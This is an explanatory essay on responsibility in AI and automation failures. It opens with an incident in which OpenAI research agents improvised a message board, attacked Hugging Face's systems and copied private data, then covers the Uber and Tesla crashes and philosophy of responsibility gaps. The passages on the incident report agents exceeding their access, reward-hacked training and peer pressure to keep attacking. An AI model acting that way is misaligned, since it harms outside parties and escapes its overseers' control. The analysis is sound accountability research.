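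A third reading focuses on the organisation's responsibility. Ranjit Singh, who studies how AI affects society, argues that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the company's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted. The human decisions involved give this argument a good deal of support. No person directed the attack, but people at OpenAI chose the tasks, the budgets and the shared service, switched off safeguards, and kept the test going after an alert. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also addressed his demands to the company. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences and for the release of details about the hack.

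Singh's reading is mainly about who should be held responsible for the incident. It can be correct even if the research model was unusually prone to this behaviour, because OpenAI trained that model and decided to run it. An engineer can't use it to determine whether the same test would have ended the same way with a different model.

### The same agents in other conditions

The best evidence that the arrangement mattered comes from differences between tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

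(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents all took their tasks from the same benchmark and mostly ran on the same model, so disposition alone does not easily explain this difference. But the figure exaggerates the effect on the attack itself, because a stuck agent has more reason to name its task when it asks for help, and agents discussing a task did not necessarily join the attack. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they could reason for longer.

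In another comparison, made after the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds.

If the experiments used the research model, this would be strong evidence that the same agents behave differently in another arrangement, but OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. "Could fall" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and assessing its remedies was outside their remit.

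Other evidence suggests that the research model carried a tendency from one situation to another. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more as training went on. In one case, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant during training, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

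These training tasks were quite unlike ExploitGym, except that in both the agent could not complete the task with the tools it was supposed to use. They show a disposition that appears in many kinds of work when the agent can't succeed by the proper means, but they don't show that the model would attack anyone when its task was possible.

The history also makes it hard to separate the two explanations. OpenAI trained the research model partly during the period when agents had a message board and internet access through Artifactory. The agents that rebuilt the board in July may have done so because their setup again encouraged it, or because training in the earlier setup had taught their model to look for a board. If the second explanation is true, an investigator who examined only the events of July would attribute to the model a habit that OpenAI's earlier setup had helped create.

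### Other agents in the same conditions

GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest thing to a control. Its agents also used the board, reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private data, so this behavior was not unique to the research model.

Agents on the two models seem to have differed in how readily they joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts from 1,074 agents on the research model and 122 on Sol that had used the main board. If about 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then about 35 of the 122 Sol agents (29%) joined, compared with about 665 of the 1,074 research-model agents (62%). The comparison is crude, since the 5% is approximate and the two groups may have had different tasks, budgets and starting times. It still suggests that the model made some difference among agents that could all read the same messages.

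Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the rate for all agents, because the company has not published how many it started on each model. The total was in the tens of thousands, so well over nine in ten never used the board. Many of those agents may have had tasks they could solve, or may never have noticed the other agents. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the board, so they had no comparison group.

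On 19 July, in a separate run, agents using a third model regained administrator control of Artifactory with material the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI did not intend to release this model either. The case somewhat supports the structural explanation, but these agents started with an advantage the first ones lacked, and they did not attack Hugging Face.

All three models came from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents also improvised message boards, which suggests that this part of the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, described earlier, came closer to a proper test of the model's effect because it changed the model and kept the exercise the same. Two newer Claude models were much less willing to take a severely harmful action than the model in the incident, but they still did so in some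 runs. So changing the model can greatly reduce the danger in a fixed arrangement, even if it doesn't remove it.

The comparisons fit the last row of the table better than the other two. The arrangement strongly affected which agents went looking for help, and models differed in what they did once they found it. How much the arrangement and the model each contributed is still uncertain.

### What the refusals show

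Reports that some agents "refused" need careful interpretation. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that noticed another uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, judged this to be "malicious activity" and decided not to take part. A second agent decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it should not have had.

Roughly 500 agents used the board and did not attack, but not all of them refused, since some of their runs had ended before the attack began. The 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack are a better group for estimating refusals. More than 90% of them joined the attack, so at most about 50 did not, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

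Almost all the agents ran on one model, so even one clear refusal shows that neither the arrangement nor the model determined what every agent would do. Copies of a model can act differently because they have read different messages or because of chance in how the model generates text. To find out which, somebody would have to restart the agent many times from just before it refused. If it refused in 95 of 100 replays, something in its situation had made the difference, but if it refused in only two, the original refusal was mostly chance.

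The agents both restrained one another and pressed one another to continue. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and accepted another agent's veto of the email as social engineering. In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, and a second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An explanation based only on the agents' individual characteristics would leave out both exchanges.

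A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no user to notify. The test apparently gave them no obvious way to report a problem, which is a fault in the setup. But the agents did not look for one either, though they had put enormous effort into finding other ways out of the test.

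### What the investigators could not examine

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could trace nearly all the messages in a random sample to the agents that wrote them. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

Their remit, however, left out much of what a structural explanation needs, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, so the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's research cluster fell outside it. It also left out much of what an explanation by disposition needs, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other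 circumstances.

Most of the evidence about what staff knew and decided therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how readers judge it. The company deserves credit for publishing the advice of 27 June, which does not make it look good. But no outsider has established why the responders gave that advice, what they could see at the time, or whether they had the authority to stop the test themselves.

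The outside findings also depend on an OpenAI model. The investigators had more material than people could read in six days, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors, besides being credulous in the way described earlier, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

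The investigators could not run the research model, which is the most serious gap for the present question. In its general proposal for such investigations, METR had asked for access to every model involved, but OpenAI had blocked access to this one, even for its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution after such an incident, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would have behaved differently in another arrangement.

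### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The incident makes it fairly clear which experiments to run. Each would need a sealed copy of the July environment, with a simulated Hugging Face in place of the real one. The simulation would also have to convince the agents, since an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

1. **Change the model and keep everything else.** Researchers would run the research model, GPT-5.6 Sol and several models from other companies on the same tasks, with the same budgets and the same messages on the board. Similar rates of attack would favour the structural explanation. A high rate for the research model alone would point to its disposition.
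2. **Compare versions of one model from different stages of training.** OpenAI found that improper probing rose during training. If it still has an early version, it could put the early and late versions in the July arrangement. They would share a design and much of their training, so a large difference would be good evidence that later training had produced the tendency.
3. **Change one part of the arrangement at a time.** Some agents would get only solvable tasks, some would have no way to contact one another, and some would have short budgets. Others would keep the July conditions but could report a task as impossible without losing marks. This last change is cheap, and the unsolved tasks suggest that it might do a great deal.
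4. **Change what the other agents say.** A new agent would find a board on which its peers were attacking, a board on which they had refused, or an empty one. The model and the task would stay the same, so any difference would come from the messages.

The third and fourth experiments should use groups as well as single agents. A single agent might never attack in any of these conditions, while a group of 1,000 might attack regularly because one agent finds a way in and tells the others. Testing only single agents would then make the model look safer than it is in a group.

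The experiments also have to test each model under each arrangement. Suppose, with invented figures, that the research model attacks in 60% of runs under the July conditions and in 2% when it can report an impossible task, while another model attacks in 5% and 1%. Changing the arrangement cuts the research model's rate by 58 percentage points, and changing the model under the July conditions cuts it by 55. These reductions add up to 113 points, though the original rate was only 60%. In such a case there is no sensible way to assign one share of the attacks to the structure and another to the agents, because either change alone would prevent most of them.

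OpenAI was right to begin making repairs without waiting for experiments like these. It is isolating its tests more strictly, monitoring agents' reasoning more widely, training models to stay within bounds and changing how staff respond to alerts. Because it is making these changes at about the same time, a drop in similar incidents would not by itself show whether better conditions or better models were responsible.

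## Whether the human supervisor had control: two crashes involving driving automation

No outsider has established whether the OpenAI responders who let the June test continue had the authority to stop it. That matters because it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for failing in a role that nobody could have performed well. Much fuller public records on this point exist for two car crashes, one in Arizona in 2018 and one in Florida in 2019, in which a person was supposed to be watching while software drove.

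Driving automation has changed a great deal since the two crashes. Uber's car was an unfinished prototype, Tesla has altered its software, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. But many people now supervise AI agents at work, and their position is often similar to that of the drivers in these crashes.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

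One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. After an automatic shutdown, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the backup pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

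Elish accepts that the operators' actions helped cause the accident and made it worse, but she objects to judging those actions in isolation. The term therefore fits only when a person gets more blame than their control justifies, so an investigator has to find out how much control that person had.

### What the Uber car detected

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* identifies the operator in the driver's seat as Rafaela Vasquez. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between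 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
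| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and began a one-second pause | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel | Began to steer |

The software detected Herzberg early but never identified her as crossing the road. The goals it could assign to a pedestrian did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did so. Each time her classification changed, it restarted its prediction without using her earlier positions.

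The software did not brake hard even when it predicted a collision. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the software wait one second in any emergency that called for heavy braking. The operator got no signal that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg and travelling at 40 mph.

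The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

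### What the operator and Uber did

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber prohibited operators from using phones. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

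An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. Nothing blocked the view, and the investigators found that the street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

But Uber had also given its operators a job that people do badly. The NTSB cites research consistently showing that people are poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse when failures are rare. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

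Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to expect that others were breaking it too. It dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means watching a system less carefully because it usually works. But the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so an uneventful drive that evening can't have made her complacent, though her 73 earlier laps might have.

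### How investigators and prosecutors differed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against their complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

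The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, although this division looks like a ranking of blame. Its priorities are clearer from its six recommendations, which it addressed to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber. It addressed none to operators, since replacing one inattentive operator would leave the next one in the same job.

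Prosecutors, by contrast, charged the operator but not Uber. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney for Yavapai County, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had the case because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. The question of whether to charge the operator went back to Maricopa County, which had not decided by that November, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

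Neither result has to be a mistake, because the investigators wanted to prevent the next crash and the prosecutors had to decide whether a particular defendant had committed a crime. Vasquez broke a clear rule on camera. Uber's failings were several decisions by different people about braking, staffing and supervision, and a prosecutor would have had to show that they amounted to an offence. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, so she did not have its conclusions about Uber's safety culture.

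MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* notes that the investigation extensively documented the design decisions, safety culture and gaps in regulation, but that these received little attention in court. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, but Vasquez was the only one convicted of a crime.

Elish's idea therefore fits this case only in part. Vasquez could see the road and reach the brake. Endangerment requires recklessness, and streaming a show while responsible for a moving car can fairly be called reckless. But she did not choose to disable the Volvo's braking or to work alone. People who remember the crash only as the fault of a driver who was watching television are blaming her for those decisions too.

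### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury assigned fault to both the driver and the manufacturer after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control speed but required the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

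McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, as reported in 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. That left 67% for McGee. These percentages were the jury's judgment of fault rather than calculated causal shares. The jury put the compensation for the victims at $129 million in total, and Tesla had to pay its portion:

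0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's bill to about $243 million.

The dispute at trial was largely about what McGee could reasonably have believed. He testified that he expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But a driver may press the accelerator because he believes that the car will still brake for an obstacle, and whether that belief is reasonable depends on what the manufacturer has told him.

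The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, September 2026). In a filing, Tesla blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026). The appeal was still undecided then, so the verdict could still be overturned.

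Much of the money awarded is punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, or $387 million if it counts the full $129 million. The punitive award is already within the higher limit.

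Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible and because Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The second reason is stronger, since punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, while the jury's percentages only compare its fault with McGee's. A company could be less at fault than a very reckless driver and still deserve punishment.

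Tesla has also changed Autopilot since the crash. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen the alerts that tell drivers to pay attention, after the federal regulator found that the existing controls might not prevent misuse.

### Supervising today's AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may have nothing to look at as obvious as the pedestrian a driver can see through the windscreen. Passi and Singh (2026) found this during fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, which they report in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists set agents ordinary research tasks and then checked the results.

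One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures over the group. It returned a tidy file with numbers in the range that the scientists had set as correct, so anyone who checked only the output would have accepted it. When the scientists reviewed how the agent had done the work, they discovered that it had used one fly to stand for all the others, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

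Another kind of error was even harder to see. Agents sometimes moved data between two programming languages, one of which numbers items from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooked this difference, every label shifted by one video frame. The program still ran and the graph still looked plausible, but the labels no longer matched the flies' movements.

Giving the supervisor a complete record doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. The refund supervisor could read about 290 words in 72 seconds. A well-chosen display can help more. The lead researcher in the laboratory used a simple graph of the movement of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when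 it walks. If the lines did not alternate, he knew at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

This fieldwork shows how errors escape review but not how often. The scientists had expert knowledge, tested the agents after each run, and were particularly interested in finding mistakes, so supervisors in ordinary workplaces will probably miss more.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a suggestion tool, not an agent. In it, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

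| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The more experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. No patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than they would at work. Still, they would be a weak safeguard against the system's mistakes in a hospital.

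### Four tests of real control

Passi and Singh argue that an approval button is of little use unless the supervisor knows the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can change its course in time. They recommend assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. Together, these points give four practical tests of whether a supervisor had real control. Laws that require human oversight address some of the same points.

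| Test | Uber operator | Refund supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Information: could they see what was going wrong? | Clear view of the road, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | The customer's message never reached them |
| Time: could they understand it and act? | Two to four seconds if they were watching | 72 seconds for each case |
| Authority: could they stop it without being penalised? | Could brake or steer at any moment | Could refuse a payment, but would fall behind the quota |
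| Training: did they know how the system fails and what to do? | Three weeks, including practice with pedestrian dummies | Would need to know that some records are in cents |

The authority test includes a question about penalties because people use a power less when they lose something by using it, as the managers in the Boston University experiment did.

Vasquez does fairly well on these tests, and the refund supervisor does badly on at least the first two. So it would be reasonable to blame Vasquez more than the supervisor, although both failed to stop a software mistake.

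However, the tests have to cover a whole shift as well as the final seconds. Vasquez could have looked up at any given moment, but that doesn't mean people in her job could reliably keep watching for hours while almost nothing happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators are looking away 2% of the time and have to intervene in 500 emergencies a year. The company should expect them to miss about ten a year, even though the operator could have caught each one. Operators are responsible for looking away, but the company is also responsible for relying on them never to do so.

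### The case for blaming the supervisor

Many people would object that this makes too many excuses for someone who ignored a clear duty. Uber employed Vasquez because its unfinished software would make mistakes. She knew the rule about phones, had practised for pedestrians who step into the road, and told investigators that she routinely encountered such pedestrians. Because she wasn't watching the road, her failure was not an error of judgment. If a poorly designed job excused that, operators would have less reason to watch, and the job would become even less safe.

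Manufacturers make a similar argument about McGee. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association told the Eleventh Circuit that the Benavides verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. Drivers reached for dropped phones long before cars could steer themselves, and nobody suggested then that the manufacturer should pay.

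The objection is right about the individuals. Both had a clear duty and an easy way to fulfil it, and the Miami jury gave McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla. But it doesn't clear the companies, because more than one party can be at fault. The comparison with older cars also leaves out that, without automation, a driver who stops steering soon drifts out of the lane, so he has a strong reason to look up. Autopilot removed that reason, so its maker could foresee that some drivers would look away for longer.

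The objection also applies only to people who neglect a duty, not to those who try to fulfil it and can't. A refund supervisor who reads every case for the full 72 seconds and still doesn't notice the missing unit hasn't neglected that duty. But the trace records only "approved" both for that supervisor and for one who approves everything unread, so the two look the same from the outside.

A company can test whether the supervisor or the job is at fault before anything goes wrong by planting errors. Suppose it gives each of ten supervisors 100 payments with wrong amounts over several months, and blocks those payments from going out. If nine supervisors catch about 90 and the tenth catches 20, the tenth probably isn't doing the job. If all ten catch about 20, the job is at fault, and dismissing one supervisor would change nothing. Uber wouldn't have needed to plant errors, because it already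 had video of where its operators were looking.

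## Whether a failure can leave nobody responsible

Suppose the refund company has fixed everything that went wrong with the $5,000 payment. Its records have a currency field, the checking agent reads the customer's own message, and the supervisor has ten minutes for each difficult claim. Then a customer asks for $50 and attaches a receipt. The decision agent overlooks the receipt, calls the claim fraudulent and writes in its summary that the customer sent no proof of purchase. The checking agent finds nothing in the message to contradict this. The decision agent made no such mistake in 10,000 test cases, so the supervisor relies on its summary and closes the customer's account.

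A clerk who ignored a receipt on his desk would be careless, and the customer could blame him. Here the supervisor acted reasonably on the information available, the company tested its agents, and many philosophers think today's AI agents can't deserve blame. If every person and agent performed their role acceptably, can anyone be blamed for the failure?

### From explanation to blame

A functional explanation can't establish whether anyone is responsible for a failure, because performing a role and acting well are different standards. In the $5,000 case, the checking agent did exactly what its role required, but somebody had designed the role badly. To assign blame, an investigator still has to find a person who meets the conditions for blameworthiness, and that might well be the role's designer.

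People who say "the system failed" often stop before looking for anyone responsible. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens's warning that a complex organisation can turn a deliberate human act into a sort of "act of God". Blaming the system then excuses everyone, including those who built it.

But a structural explanation can also identify people whose decisions contributed to the failure, such as those at Uber who removed the second operator and those at OpenAI who kept a test running after an alert. The closed account is a harder case because the people who designed the process also seem to have been careful.

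### Unpredictable machines and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of case in 2004. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that nobody can be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because its makers and operators can't in principle predict its behaviour. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that "cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

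List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this passage and adapts a more exact definition from Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap exists if three things are true:

1. Something that can act, but that we don't regard as able to bear responsibility, does X.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for X.
3. A normal human who had done X would have been responsible for it.

The third condition excludes mistakes that any careful person might have made. The case of the closed account meets it, since a clerk should have seen the receipt. If the agent can't bear responsibility, the case also meets the first condition, and only the second remains to be settled.

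List doubts, with good reason, that unpredictability alone excuses makers and operators. The company couldn't predict this particular mistake, but 10,000 tests without an error are still statistically compatible with an error rate of about 3 in 10,000. If it handles 100,000 claims a year, it should have allowed for up to 30 such mistakes a year. If it did, and let customers appeal quickly to a person, it may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask. If it closed accounts without allowing appeals, its managers are to blame for taking an avoidable risk with its customers.

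The problem of many hands can arise without machines. Dennis Thompson, who named it in 1980, was writing about government officials. He thought it difficult "even in principle" to identify which of them were morally responsible for a decision. But some of them may be responsible even if it is hard to tell which. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) say it is too quick to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility must fall short.

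List discusses the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Despite long legal proceedings, no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm, and the law didn't treat the company itself as answerable.

### Decision rules that leave nobody responsible

Some theorists have studied whether better decision rules could prevent gaps. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees consider a person responsible for an outcome if the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, causally contributed to the outcome, and had an alternative less likely to contribute to it. They call an outcome a responsibility void if nobody meets all these conditions.

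For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Both contributed to the failure to meet, but neither had a better option at the time. (One might still blame them for forgetting to agree on a place, which is a separate, earlier omission.)

Braham and van Hees then ask whether a group can avoid voids without splitting responsibility into parts, which they call fragmentation. Suppose a university committee has one vote each for Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. For the member who voted for Charlie, it is the other way round. Only the chair is responsible for every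 feature of the result.

They prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, a group can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation or has a dictator, meaning one member who can force any outcome. Investigators already accept fragmentation when they hold one person responsible for a badly designed record and another for a careless approval, so the result matters less to them than to a customer who wants one person to answer for everything.

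The proof assumes that every member can bear responsibility. If the committee's chair were an AI agent that can't bear it, no one would be responsible for every feature of Ben's appointment. A mixed system may therefore have responsibility voids that the same procedure would not have if people filled every role.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter test. An agent, human or artificial, is responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if no agent passes the test, and "diffusion" if more than one does. Diffusion is a problem because each can blame the others.

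The order of decisions can affect who, if anyone, is responsible. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and all three pick different colours. If they chose at the same time, nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If Ann chose first and the men could see her choice, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible.

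But changing the order doesn't always help. Suppose either of two refund supervisors can release a payment, and both approve a wrong one. The first could not be sure of stopping it, because the second might still have approved it. The second could not stop it once the first had approved. If payment required both approvals, each could have stopped it alone, so responsibility would be diffused across both instead of resting with neither. Jiang and Naumov make the same point about a prisoner who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and a governor support clemency. If the board refuses, nobody is responsible on their definition.

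That is a strange conclusion about a board that condemns an innocent person, and it follows from the definition. Under Braham and van Hees's test, the board is responsible because it would have avoided contributing to the death by supporting clemency. Each supervisor is responsible for the same reason. Their test seems closer to ordinary judgment, since a supervisor who knowingly approves a wrong payment can't excuse himself by pointing out that a colleague would have approved it anyway.

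Jiang and Naumov's main result is how hard it is to check a decision procedure for gaps and diffusion. To show that a procedure has no gaps, an analyst must find, for every bad outcome, an agent who had an action that would have prevented it however the others responded. Even if each agent acts only once and in a fixed order, this problem is among the hardest in a class called Π₃, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as systems grow. Checking for diffusion is somewhat easier, in the class Π₂, and so is checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion. As with causal shares, the difficulty matters mainly for large systems, since five roles with two options each give only 32 combinations to examine.

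They also report an earlier result by Naumov and Tao that is more useful to designers. If all agents know what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps exactly when, however the decision unfolds, some agent at some point can settle it either way. A head of refunds with the final say would be such an agent, but so is the supervisor who closed the account after reading a false summary. A procedure can have no gap on paper because it gives the last decision to someone who doesn't know enough to make it.

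### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim about mixed systems. They argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. They require four things of any such division:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected an outcome get a share of responsibility for it.
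- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing their own action and what they had observed.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. It also assumes that each AI agent behaves partly as a human would want and partly by its own policy, that the loop settles into a single stable state, and that agents can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it.

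An agent's autonomy in the theorem is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and let C be the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof then has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can have a share.
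2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most C(1 − Λ).
3. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/C

With three members, the limit on Λ is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, the members' shares can add up to at most 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits can't help unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

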